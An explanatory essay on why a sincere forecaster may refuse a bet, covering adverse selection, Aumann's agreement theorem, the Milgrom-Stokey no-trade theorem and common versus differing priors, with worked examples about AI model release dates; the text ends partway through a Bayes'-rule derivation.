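# Refusing a bet because the other side may know more: no-trade theorems, adverse selection and wagers about AI

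## Why can an offer to bet be a reason to refuse it?

In a bet, two people agree that one will pay the other if an uncertain event happens, and the other will pay if it does not. Philosophers and economists have used bets since the 1920s to measure how strongly a person believes something. In public argument, an offer to bet often serves as a test of sincerity, and anyone who makes a confident forecast but declines to bet on it can expect to be accused of never having believed it.

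In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok gave the best-known version of the accusation that people who refuse to bet don't believe what they say. He argued that betting costs a bullshitter more than an honest speaker, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. His colleague Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2017), told readers to stop following pundits who refuse to bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan applied the argument to people who expect AI to destroy humanity. He thinks they would be borrowing heavily if they took the idea seriously.

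People sometimes refuse a bet because they don't believe their own forecast, but someone who fully believes theirs can also have a reason to refuse. The offer is evidence that the bet may favor the person proposing it, who has usually thought about whether it is a good one, may know something about the outcome, and has often chosen the terms.

### What a bet is worth

Suppose Alice says there is an 80% chance that an AI developer will release its next large model by the end of March. Ben offers her a $100 bet at even odds, so she wins $100 from him if the model comes out in time and pays him $100 if it doesn't. Ben is the offerer, and Alice, who must accept or refuse the bet, is the taker.

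The odds of a bet set how much one side risks relative to the other. They imply a probability, which is the chance of the event at which the bet breaks even. Alice puts $100 into a pot of $200, so the implied probability is 100/200, or 50%. If Ben had asked her to risk $400 to win $100, it would have been 400/500, or 80%. Philosophers call this number the betting quotient. Berkovitz defines it in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* as the price of the bet divided by the prize, and a person will buy the bet only if their degree of belief in the event is at least that high.

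The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a taker gives the event probability p, wins W if it happens and loses L if it does not, the expected value is pW − (1 − p)L. For Alice, this is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60. By her own stated numbers, she gives up an expected $60 if she refuses, which is why people find the refusal suspicious. If she had to risk $400 to win $100, her expected value would be zero, and refusing would give no reason for suspicion.

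### The coin that one person has seen

The arithmetic above used Alice's probability from before Ben spoke. A coin toss shows how relying on that probability can go wrong. Suppose a friend tosses a coin you know is fair, looks at the result and covers it. The friend now has private information, meaning evidence about the outcome that one side has and the other lacks. On your evidence, the chance of heads is still 50%. But if you let the friend choose a side in a $10 bet at even odds, you will lose $10 every time.

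Naming different odds doesn't help. Suppose you set a price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and your friend may either buy it from you or sell it to you at that price. At 70 cents, if the coin shows heads, your friend buys and you lose 30 cents. If it shows tails, your friend sells you a worthless ticket and you lose 70 cents. Your average loss is 50 cents, and it is the same at any price of x dollars, because you lose 1 − x on heads and x on tails. You can protect yourself only by declining to trade or by keeping a gap between your buying and selling prices. Traders call that gap a bid-ask spread. In betting, it is the range of odds at which a person won't bet on either side.

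Suppose you only suspect that the friend has looked. Let q be the probability that they have, and assume that a friend who hasn't looked picks a side at random. At even odds for $10, your expected value is −$10 × q, which is negative for any q above zero. The economist Stephen Morris (1997) builds a general argument on this point in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*. He explains why someone won't bet on either side at their own odds by assuming only that they see some chance that the other side knows more, which he considers a modest assumption.

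He is right about bets at a person's own odds, but generous odds can make a bet worth taking even when the other side may know more. If the friend pays $12 when you win and collects $10 when you lose, the bet is worth $1 to you when the friend hasn't looked and costs you $10 when the friend has. It is worth taking as long as q is below 1/11, about 9%. So before Alice dismisses an apparent $60 because Ben might know something, she needs some idea of how likely that is.

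### The probability given the offer

To calculate the bet's expected value, Alice needs the probability that the model comes out by the end of March *given that Ben has offered this bet*. This can differ from the probability she would give without considering the offer, which would have been the right answer if someone had asked her over lunch what she thought.

Alice can revise her probability after Ben's offer with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Her 80% probability that the release is on schedule is the same as odds of 4 to 1. To get her new odds, she multiplies the old ones by the probability that Ben would make the offer if the release is on schedule, divided by the probability that he would make it if the release has slipped. If he is four times as likely to make the offer when the release has slipped, her odds fall to 1 to 1 and the even-odds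 bet stops being attractive. Some invented figures show how much her new odds depend on who Ben is.

| Who Ben is | Chance he offers if the release is on schedule | Chance he offers if it has slipped | Alice's probability after the offer | Expected value of the bet to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who challenges every optimist he meets | 30% | 30% | 80% | +$60 |
| A well-read outsider | 10% | 20% | 67% | +$33 |
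| An employee of the developer | 5% | 40% | 33% | −$33 |

The odds, the stake and Alice's original forecast are the same in every row. With the outsider she ought to lower her probability and accept anyway. With the employee she ought to refuse, and her refusal is no evidence at all that the original 80% was insincere. (Whether she may go on saying 80% afterwards is a separate matter, and the slogan "bet or update" is one answer to it.)

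An offer to bet can reveal little about what the person making it knows. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, Freddie deBoer, an essayist and AI sceptic, publicly challenged Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, to a bet covering the next three years. DeBoer explained that a wager had become the only way to get anybody to take scepticism seriously. Someone with that motive would probably make the offer with or without special evidence, so the offer should move Alexander's probability very little.

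The employee's offer is a case of adverse selection, in which people tend to offer deals that are good for them and so bad for whoever accepts. Employees who know that the release is on schedule mostly keep quiet, so the offers that reach Alice come disproportionately from those with bad news. George Akerlof described the best-known example in a 1970 paper on used cars. The seller knows whether the car is a dud and the buyer does not, so a buyer who offers the price of an average car attracts mostly cars worth less than that. Buyers then lower their offers, owners of good cars stop selling, and in the worst case the market disappears.

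Caplan concedes on Econlib that a single bet shows little, but he argues that his record, which by 2017 stood at 14 wins out of 14, almost certainly reflects superior knowledge and judgement. If he is right, anyone to whom he offers a fifteenth bet has reason to think it a bad one to take. A reader commenting on his post added that a long winning streak can come either from knowing the subject or from being careful about the odds. Either explanation should make the next person wary of accepting his bet.

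### What the founders of subjective probability noticed

The people who first proposed measuring belief by betting already knew all this. Their work led to the theory Leonard Savage set out in 1954, in which a rational person can put a probability on any event. As Morris describes it, this implies that the person should accept a bet in either direction at the matching odds. Tabarrok applied the same standard to the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model in late 2012 gave Barack Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 for re-election. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that Silver should be willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds, and that a coin toss could decide which.

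Tabarrok meant the coin toss to show that Silver would have no stake in a particular winner, but it also stops Silver's opponent from picking the side. The classic thought experiment about betting and belief lacks this protection. As Berkovitz describes it, a person's degrees of belief set the odds and a cunning bookie decides which way each bet goes. You lose every time to the friend with the covered coin under the same arrangement.

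Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher whose 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" is one of the two founding texts, thought that proposing bets was a fundamentally sound way to measure belief. But he warned, in a passage Morris quotes at the head of his paper, that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote the other founding text in 1937, added a footnote in 1964 admitting a shortcoming: the people who take the other side may have better information, or may even know the outcome already, as in the covered coin example. He wrote that dealing with this problem would require game theory, the study of decisions in which each person must consider what others know and will do.

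According to Berkovitz, de Finetti came to think that a bookie's presence gives people a reason to announce probabilities other than their real ones, and he turned to a variant of the Brier score, which needs no bookie. In its simplest form, a person announces a probability p and receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.16 from announcing 80%, compared with 0.25 from announcing 50% and 0.20 from announcing 100%. People therefore expect the lowest penalty when they announce the probability they believe, and there is no opponent who might know more than they do.

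The French mathematician Émile Borel saw the difficulty before either man. In a 1924 essay he gave the example of poker, where a large bet makes the other players think that the bettor has a good hand, or at least isn't bluffing. The mere fact of the bet, he wrote, "modifies the judgement which the bet is about". He suggested that studying such games closely might open a new chapter in the theory of probability, and Morris reads this as a proposal to invent game theory for this purpose.

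Morris quotes the most vivid version, a much later one that his notes attribute to John Hartigan's *Bayes Theory* (1983). You are in a room full of knowledgeable meteorologists and you announce that the probability of rain tomorrow is 95%. They all rush at you waving money. Don't you change your mind? They probably want to bet against rain. At your odds, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains costs $95. A meteorologist who is certain of rain can make only $5 by buying one, while a meteorologist who puts the probability at 60% expects to make $35 by selling you one.

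The meteorologists may have seen tomorrow's charts when you haven't. But Morris points out that you would probably still want to revise your 95% even if they had been forced to share every chart and measurement with you beforehand. Their advantage would then be expertise, because they are better at turning the same data into a probability. Professional forecasters, who are paid or ranked for their forecasts, have mostly this kind of advantage, in judgement and calibration. A taker can therefore have good reason to be wary of betting with them even when they have no private information.

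Morris's argument has a weak step, which he acknowledges. Borel defined the true probability of an event as the one that all the best-informed people would share. Under that definition, if you admit that you don't know the true probability, you admit that somebody may know more than you, but that person isn't necessarily the one offering you a bet. The economist Truman Bewley rejected the whole explanation for a different reason. He found suspicion of the other side's secret knowledge hard to reconcile with the observation that people "usually seem very fond of their own ...". Bewley may well be right about how most people think, but his objection doesn't apply to the covered coin, where suspicion is correct whether or not people tend to feel it.

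### Which refusals are about information

People also turn down bets for reasons unrelated to what the offerer knows. They may dislike risk, be unable to spare the stake, or live where the law forbids the wager. Reputation matters too. When Silver offered a critic a bet in 2012, the public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted his blog, called betting inappropriate for a *Times* journalist. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the idea that scholars should be ashamed not to bet, because he feared it would act as a tax on ideas. Caplan, quoting him on Econlib, answered that the tax would fall on people who think out loud and then won't back down under criticism.

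One way to separate these reasons from the informational ones is to hold the odds and the stake fixed and change who offers the bet. Someone who can't afford to lose $100 has the same reason to refuse whoever makes the offer, but Alice should refuse the employee and accept the man who challenges everyone. The same test applies to Caplan's remark about borrowing. A bank that lends on ordinary terms isn't betting against the end of the world, and its offer of a loan isn't evidence about AI, so adverse selection can't explain why someone who expects extinction declines to borrow. The simplest of several other explanations is that a person who puts extinction at 20% expects to be repaying the loan in the other 80% of cases.

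Three reasons to refuse remain, all concerning information. The offerer may know more than the taker, as the friend with the coin does. The offerer may have chosen a wording, deadline or judge that lets the taker be right about the world and still lose the bet. And two people who are equally well informed but hold different evidence may each treat the other's eagerness to bet as bad news and revise their estimates until neither wants the bet. This reasoning leads to the no-trade theorem: under stated assumptions, private information alone cannot bring rational people to agree on a bet from which anyone expects to gain.

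## What does the no-trade theorem prove?

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey introduced the no-trade theorem with the example of a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. He can use it to speculate in grain futures, or assume that futures prices already reflect what he has learned. Their theorem, published in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), covers any voluntary trade, including a $100 bet between two people. It implies that the trader can't expect to profit from his report if nobody had anything left to gain from trading before it arrived. The proof depends on what people know about each other's knowledge, which economists describe using the concepts of common knowledge and information partitions.

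### Common knowledge and information partitions

Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, calls a fact mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student mentions it out loud, the lateness becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

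A person's information partition sorts the possible states of the world into groups. Every state belongs to exactly one group, and the person can't tell apart the states within a group. Suppose Alice and Ben are again considering an even-odds bet on whether an AI developer will release its model by the end of March. The developer has written one of five possible internal reports, numbered 1 to 5, and Alice and Ben each have a contact who gives them a hint about the number. Alice's hints sort the reports into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Ben's sort them into {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Each of them knows how the other's hints work.

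Say the report is number 3. Alice knows that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so both know that it isn't 5. But Alice can't rule out 4, and if it were 4, Ben couldn't rule out 5. So Alice doesn't know that Ben knows it isn't 5, which means it isn't common knowledge that the report isn't number 5.

The same kind of chain gives a general test for common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state you can reach from the true one, where each step goes to a state that one of the two people can't distinguish from the state before it. From report 3 you can reach 4 through Alice and then 5 through Ben, or 2 through Ben and then 1 through Alice. So Alice and Ben's only common knowledge about the number is that it lies between 1 and 5.

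### Aumann's agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann brought this definition into economics in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He proved that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Having a common prior means that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. In his example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and start by treating every bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads while the other gets tails. The person who saw heads now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

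Aumann wrote that he published the result with some diffidence because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place. The proof uses the set of all states that the chain can reach. If it is common knowledge that Alice's probability is 2/3, then it is 2/3 in every one of her groups within that set, so the probability given the whole set is also 2/3. If it is common knowledge that Ben's probability is 1/3, the same reasoning shows that the probability given the whole set is 1/3. With a common prior, there is only one probability given that set, so Alice's 2/3 and Ben's 1/3 can't both be common knowledge.

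Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a four-state example that Aumann constructed, one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can go on disagreeing because the person at 1/3 isn't sure that the other knows the 1/3 figure. Aumann also conceded that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, which someone could take as evidence against common priors. He didn't find this conclusive, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

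### What Milgrom and Stokey assumed

A person who cares only about expected value and accepts a bet at even odds reveals that they put their chance of winning at 50% or more, but not their exact probability. Milgrom and Stokey showed that common knowledge of both sides' willingness to bet is enough to rule out a bet that either side expects to profit from.

They split the state of the world into two parts. One part, θ, can affect what people own or want, and the terms of a trade can depend on it. In Alice and Ben's bet, θ is whether the model comes out in time. The other part, x, has no direct effect on anyone's payoff but may be evidence about θ, like the internal report. The theorem has four conditions:

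1. Every trader is at least weakly risk-averse. This allows for risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected value, but it excludes people who enjoy risk.
2. The starting position is Pareto-optimal relative to trades on θ. Before the private information arrives, no trade that depends on θ could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.
3. The traders' prior beliefs are concordant, which means that they all give each signal x the same probability given each θ. In symbols, p₁(x | θ) = p₂(x | θ), and so on for every trader.
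4. After the information arrives, it is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as much as no trade. (A bet is feasible if whatever one side wins, the other side can pay.)

Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between making the trade and not making it. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, meaning that each would rather avoid a fair gamble, they don't trade.

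Concordance is a weaker condition than a common prior. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the release is on schedule and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance. Their beliefs are concordant if they agree about what the evidence would mean. They might agree that the developer would postpone its launch party with probability 10% if the release is on schedule and 40% if it has slipped. When they hear that the party has been postponed, Alice's odds that the release is on schedule fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and Ben's fall from 1:1 to 1:4. Both have fallen by a factor of four, so Alice's odds are still four times Ben's. The news changes the odds at which they would bet but gives them nothing new to disagree about.

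Alice and Ben still have their old disagreement, though. At 80% and 50%, they could both have expected to gain from a bet before any news arrived. If they hadn't already made that bet, their starting position wasn't Pareto-optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Milgrom and Stokey had in mind traders who have already made every trade they wanted in a market. Two people with a common prior, secure incomes and no bet between them also start from a Pareto-optimal position, since a bet would only add risk. A farmer whose crop may fail doesn't, because he and an insurer can both gain from a contract.

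If people interpret the same news differently, concordance fails and the news can lead them to bet. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two traders begin with identical holdings that pay the same in every state. After they interpret a public announcement differently, there is a trade that each believes would make them better off.

Milgrom and Stokey derived the common-knowledge condition, which seems very demanding, from an assumption called rational expectations. Under this assumption, each trader draws every available inference from prices and other people's actions, and knows that everyone else does the same. When such traders agree to a trade, each knows that the others accept it, each knows that the others know this, and so on.

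### Why the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after the news, it is common knowledge that everyone finds a trade acceptable, and that at least one person strictly prefers it to not trading.

1. Since acceptability is common knowledge, everyone finds the trade acceptable in every state that the chain can reach from the true one. Call this set of states R.
2. For each trader, R is made up of whole groups from their partition. The trade is acceptable to the trader in every one of those groups, so it would also be acceptable to them if they knew only that the state was somewhere in R.
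3. The traders could therefore have written a contract before any news arrived: carry out the trade if the state turns out to be in R, and otherwise do nothing. Nobody would have objected to this contract, and at least one person would have wanted it.
4. The contract's payments depend on the signals as well as on θ. For each θ, replace the payments with their average. Concordant beliefs mean that everyone calculates the same average, and risk-averse people like the new contract at least as much because it removes side bets on the signals.
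5. The new contract depends only on θ, and it would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. But the starting position was Pareto-optimal, so no such contract existed.

If everyone is strictly risk-averse, even a trade that leaves them all indifferent is impossible, because each of them would strictly prefer half of that trade to no trade.

In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (1982), the French economist Jean Tirole gave a shorter argument for pure bets, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nobody is insuring anything. He assumed that the traders share a prior and learn what they can from the price. Nobody has to trade, so nobody who is risk-neutral or risk-averse will trade while expecting a loss. The gains add up to zero, so if nobody expects a loss, nobody can expect a gain. Risk-neutral people may still trade with an expected gain of zero,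 but risk-averse people stay out.

Tirole illustrated this with the example of a seminar. A speaker states a proposition, and each member of the audience either knows nothing about it or has a counterexample in mind. Those who know nothing won't bet against someone who has worked on the topic, but those with a counterexample are keen to. The speaker realizes that only people with a counterexample would accept, so she refuses to bet with anybody. She can be right to refuse even if she has excellent reasons to believe the proposition.

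### A worked example: the five reports

Milgrom and Stokey illustrated the role of common knowledge with a table of probabilities but no story. Their numbers fit the five reports that Alice and Ben have hints about. Alice and Ben both start with the probabilities below, which make an on-time release 50% likely overall.

| Report | Probability of this report and an on-time release | Probability of this report and a late release | Chance of an on-time release given this report | Alice's group | Ben's group |
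|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | {1, 2} | {1} |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | {3, 4} | {2, 3} |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% | {3, 4} | {4, 5} |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | {5} | {4, 5} |

Ben will pay Alice $1 if the model comes out on time, and she will pay him $1 if it is late. Both are risk-neutral. The report is number 3.

Alice knows that the report is 3 or 4. For those two reports, the on-time column adds up to 0.20 and the late column to 0.10, so she puts her chance of winning at 2/3. Ben knows that the report is 2 or 3. For those two, the late column adds up to 0.20 and the on-time column to 0.10, so he also puts his chance of winning at 2/3. Each expects to make 33 cents from the other. If they are naive and consider only their own evidence, they both accept.

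Milgrom and Stokey call the next level of reasoning first-order sophistication. Alice asks what she can learn from Ben's acceptance. If the report is 3, he puts his chance of winning at 2/3 and accepts. If it is 4, he knows only that it is 4 or 5, puts his chance at 5/9 and also accepts. Since he would accept in either case, she learns nothing from his acceptance and still wants the bet. Ben reasons the same way about her.

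Alice has considered whether Ben would accept the bet, but not whether he should. The bet is fair at report 3, and her entire expected gain of 33 cents comes from report 4, where she would win three times out of four. Her gain therefore depends on Ben accepting a bet he ought to refuse.

With rational expectations, the reasoning starts from the two reports that one of them can identify for certain:

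- At report 1, Ben knows the number, sees that he would win only 20% of the time, and refuses.
- So if Alice's group is {1, 2} and Ben accepts, the report must be 2, where she would win only 25% of the time. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees {1, 2}, even though her own evidence puts her chance of winning at 5/9.
- At report 5, Alice knows the number and refuses. So if Ben's group is {4, 5} and Alice accepts, the report must be 4, where he would win only 25% of the time. He should refuse too.
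- Now suppose Alice's group is {3, 4}. Ben will refuse if the report is 4, so the bet can go ahead only if it is 3, where her chance of winning is 50%. The same is true for Ben when his group is {2, 3}.

The bet can therefore happen only at report 3, where it is worth nothing to either of them. Since both are risk-neutral, they don't mind whether they bet. If they were even slightly risk-averse, Alice would refuse at {3, 4}, Ben would refuse at {2, 3}, and they would never bet.

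Naive Alice and Ben both expected to gain, which the theorem allows because their willingness wasn't common knowledge. When the report was 3, each knew that both were willing. But Alice thought the report might be 4, in which case Ben would have thought it might be 5 and that she might refuse.

In a footnote, Milgrom and Stokey say that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark "I'd never join any club that would have me for a member." Alice is in Groucho's position when she sees {1, 2}. She would want to bet if the report is 1, but Ben won't bet with her in that case.

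### What happens when two people discuss a bet

Alice did all of this reasoning in her head, but "Don't Bet on It" (1983), by James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos, considers two bettors who talk to each other. They share a prior, and each one's partition is common knowledge. Sebenius and Geanakoplos proved that discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough private information to make it unacceptable. Sonsino (1998), in *Geanakoplos and Sebenius model with noise*, describes the result for two risk-neutral people who both expect to gain from a bet. If they keep re-evaluating it before anyone pays, one of them must reject it within a finite number of rounds.

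The five reports show how this works. Suppose Alice and Ben are naive, but in each round they say at the same time whether they still want the bet, and each remembers the other's answers. The report is 3 again, and in the first round both say yes. Ben's yes rules out 1 and Alice's rules out 5. Both already knew that the report was neither, so they learn nothing new about it, but it is now common knowledge that the report is not 1 or 5.

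In the second round both say yes again, and this time they learn something. If the report had been 4, Ben would have used Alice's first answer to rule out 5, realized that it was 4, and withdrawn. Alice therefore learns from his second yes that it is 3. If the report had been 2, Alice would have withdrawn in the second round, so Ben also learns from her second yes that it is 3. By the third round each knows that the bet is no better than a coin toss.

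The first round of answers plays the same role as the teacher's announcement in a well-known puzzle, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson retells in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. A hundred children have muddy foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. A teacher announces that at least one is muddy, which all of them can already see, and then repeatedly asks the children who know they are muddy to stand up. Nobody stands for the first 99 rounds, and each of those rounds rules out one more possibility. In the hundredth round, they all stand up.

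### Which bets the theorem rules out

The theorem applies to two people who share a prior, have no insurance motive and don't enjoy risk. If it is common knowledge between them that both are willing to bet, then neither expects to gain from the bet.

The theorem can rule out a bet even when neither side knows more than the other. With the covered coin, the friend had all the information. Alice and Ben's hints are mirror images, so neither has better information overall, but they still end up not betting.

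People can refuse to bet without giving up their stated beliefs. Suppose Alice and Ben are both slightly risk-averse and neither has told the other anything about the report. Each would refuse the bet regardless of the hint they received, so neither learns anything from the other's refusal. At report 3, Alice still thinks an on-time release is 2/3 likely, and Ben still thinks it is 1/3 likely. An onlooker who knew Alice's probability and saw her turn down even odds would be wrong to accuse her of insincerity.

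The theorem also doesn't imply that a taker should refuse every offer. Tirole listed several conditions under which rational people can want to bet, including differing priors, a need for insurance, and the presence of someone who enjoys risk or reasons poorly. If Ben is naive, he accepts at both report 3 and report 4, so Alice's bet at {3, 4} is worth 33 cents and she should take it. But she should refuse him at {1, 2} even if he is naive, because he turns the bet down at report 1 and accepts at report 2, so she loses 50 cents on average when it goes ahead. Her own evidence favors the bet in both cases, and she can only tell them apart by working out when Ben would accept.

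No real person has infinitely many levels of knowledge about another, so it matters how well the theorem holds up without them. In his talk *Trade and Information*, Stephen Morris (2009) said that even a large finite number of levels isn't enough for the theorem to hold. But he said that, with some qualifications, people come close to not trading if everyone is nearly certain that the trade is acceptable, everyone is nearly certain that everyone is nearly certain of this, and so on.

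Morris was more worried about the common prior. It is usually explained as the identical beliefs people held before they received different information, but two people who disagree about a forecast never had such a starting point. He argued that the assumption therefore needs another meaning, and cited a 2000 result by Yossi Feinberg. Feinberg showed, roughly, that people have a common prior exactly when they can't have common knowledge of a disagreement that would make them willing to trade. If that is what a common prior means, the no-trade theorem comes close to a tautology, because its assumption and its conclusion are both that people can't have common knowledge that they want to trade. Some economists have looked for results that don't need the assumption. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) identifies a condition on what people can verify about an asset that rules out commonly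 known trade, whatever their priors are.

This weakens the theorem as a reason to expect that people won't bet. It does much less to weaken the advice that a taker should consider under what conditions the offerer would want the bet, since Alice needs that advice even if Ben is naive.

### Glasner's objection

Milgrom and Stokey concluded from their theorem that any attempt to speculate on private information puts that information into prices, so the information is worth nothing even to the person who has it. The economist David Glasner thinks this is obviously false. In *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), he wrote that the argument would have been important if they had presented it as a reductio ad absurdum, a demonstration that rational expectations must be wrong because it leads to an absurd result.

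At the end of their paper, Milgrom and Stokey themselves ask why traders bother to gather information if they can't profit from it, and how information gets into prices if informed traders don't trade. They call these questions disturbing. They reply that only a model of how prices form can answer them, and that their theorem applies to every such model with rational expectations. Glasner answers that assuming rational expectations removes the need for a theory of price formation, because it means assuming that everyone can already calculate the equilibrium price.

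Milgrom and Stokey proved that traders in their model can infer the relevant news from the change in relative prices without knowing anything about other people's wealth, tastes or prior beliefs. Glasner objects that any price change could have several causes. That is true of real markets, where prices also move when someone needs cash, but not of the model, where only information arrives between the two rounds of trading.

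When two people bet, his objection matters mainly as a complaint about how much reasoning the theorem demands of them. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021) examines how far people can fall short of that standard of reasoning. He points out that a partition describes someone like Sherlock Holmes, who learned something from a dog that did nothing in the night. Most people are more like Dr. Watson in that they take signals at face value, forget things, and don't notice when nothing happens. Geanakoplos found that people can make some of these errors and still not bet against each other in equilibrium. It takes worse errors before it can be common knowledge that they are betting against each other, and still worse errors before they can agree to disagree.

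Glasner's question about where prices come from also applies to betting odds. In the five-report example, neither Alice nor Ben chose the even odds, so each could learn only from whether the other said yes or no. In most real bets, the person offering the bet picks the odds, and the taker can learn something from that choice too.

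## When will rational people bet all the same, and at what odds?

People bet on horses and trade grain futures every day, so at least one of the no-trade theorem's conditions must often fail. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, conclude that private information can lead people to trade only if they have some other reason to trade. Several of Tirole's exceptions are reasons of this kind. One is that traders have different priors, though economists disagree about whether rational people can.

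### Reasons to bet that have nothing to do with information

Suppose Ben teaches a course on the AI developer's current model and will lose $1,000 in bookings if the new one comes out on time. He and Alice both put the chance of an on-time release at 50%, and neither has had any hints. He pays her $55 for a ticket that returns $100 if the model is on time. On average he loses $5, as he would on an insurance policy, and she makes $5. They both want the bet even though they agree about everything and both know it. If Alice knows about the course, she can infer very little about the release from Ben's offer.

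A person who enjoys betting is a similar counterparty, since they accept slightly bad odds for the fun. A person who bets to make a public point, or who has misjudged the odds, is another. All of them offer bets that are good for the other side and give informed people somebody to trade with. Fudenberg and Levine cite a 2004 model by Felipe Zurita in which the gains from balancing portfolios allow people to trade on information even with common knowledge.

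A lack of common knowledge can also let a bet go ahead, as it did when Alice and Ben were naive about the five reports, but it's a poor basis for betting more than once. According to the table of probabilities, naive Alice and Ben would bet whenever the report was 2, 3 or 4, and each would expect to make between 11 and 33 cents per bet. But over many such bets, each would win half and make nothing.

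Fudenberg and Levine proved a general version of this. In their model, people play the same trading game repeatedly. They needn't share a prior or know how the others play, but they do know how well off they would have been without trading. If they are risk-averse and have no other reason to trade, whenever trade continues, somebody is doing worse than they would by staying out. Even a simple learner would notice this, so in the long run the trading stops. The result offers less protection to someone who makes one large bet on a question that will take 20 years to settle, because they can't learn from repeated bets.

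### Can rational people have different priors?

Alice's 80% and Ben's 50% in the last section came from different priors, not private information. If she buys a $100 ticket from him for $65, each expects to make $15. They can tell each other everything they know and still want the bet.

Aumann, whose agreement theorem assumes a common prior, didn't think rational people could have different priors. In a 1987 paper on game theory, he accepted that people with different information may hold different probabilities, but he saw no rational basis for this among people who have always had the same information. Economists call this view the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who built the common prior into game theory in the late 1960s.

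The economist Robin Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, notes that most intellectuals regard disagreement as rational and are surprised to learn that theory often implies otherwise. He argues for common priors by considering where priors come from. Suppose Alice learns that a genetic accident gave her an optimistic temperament and Ben a gloomier one, and that she could as easily have had his. The accident had no connection with the developer's schedule, so neither temperament is evidence about the release. She can reasonably keep a different prior only if she thinks that whatever produced hers was a better guide to the truth than whatever produced his. Hanson argues that if they agree about the origins of their priors, they ought to have the same one.

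The economist Faruk Gul disagreed with Aumann in a 1998 comment. Savage's theory derives a person's probabilities from that person's choices, and nothing in it requires different people's probabilities to match. Gul also doubted whether beliefs from an imaginary time before anyone had information describe anything real. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, had already asked why economists let people have their own tastes without justification but in practice have been unwilling to let them have their own probabilities, even though both are part of Savage's theory.

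Some economists have kept the assumption of common priors for fear that a model without it could predict anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting this argument and looks for results that hold when priors differ. Hedoin instead defends common priors by appealing to symmetric reasoning, which means roughly that people in a shared situation expect each other to draw the same conclusions from it. That could explain why members of one profession share a prior, but it doesn't mean that every rational person must share one.

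Suppose two people have different priors but agree about which states are possible. Game theorists have proved that a model with a common prior can reproduce their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. So an interviewer could not show that their priors differ by asking any finite list of questions about what each thinks the other thinks.

Hanson's argument seems strongest when a person can trace a prior to something arbitrary, such as temperament or upbringing. It has less force when the prior reflects a judgement about which past cases resemble the present one, because each person can then honestly claim to have judged better. Long-range forecasts about AI mostly depend on such judgements. For a release date, both sides can look up how often the developer has been late. But when asked whether AI will do most paid work by 2045, one forecaster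 may start from the Industrial Revolution and another from decades of failed promises about automation, and reading the same material will not force them to agree.

If Gul and Morris are right, those two forecasters can both rationally expect to gain from a bet, and the no-trade theorem gives neither a reason to refuse. On Hanson's view, at least one of them has made a mistake, but a forecaster with good grounds for thinking the mistake is the other's can still take the bet.

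### The price of suspicion

Whatever Alice's reason for betting, she needs to allow for the chance that Ben knows the outcome, and she can calculate by how much. Let E be an on-time release, and let p be her probability of E before he speaks. Let w be the chance that Ben knows the outcome, and r the chance that he would make this offer if he didn't. Assume that if Ben knows the outcome, he always offers a bet he is sure to win and never offers one he is sure to lose.

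Suppose he asks her to bet on E, so that he wins if the release is late.

- If E is true, he makes the offer only if he is ignorant of the outcome. The chance of that is (1 − w)r.
- If E is false, he makes it if he is ignorant and happens to, or if he knows. The chance is (1 − w)r + w.

By Bayes' rule, her probability of E given the offer is

p(1 − w)r / [p(1 − w)r + (1 − p)((1 − w)r + w)].

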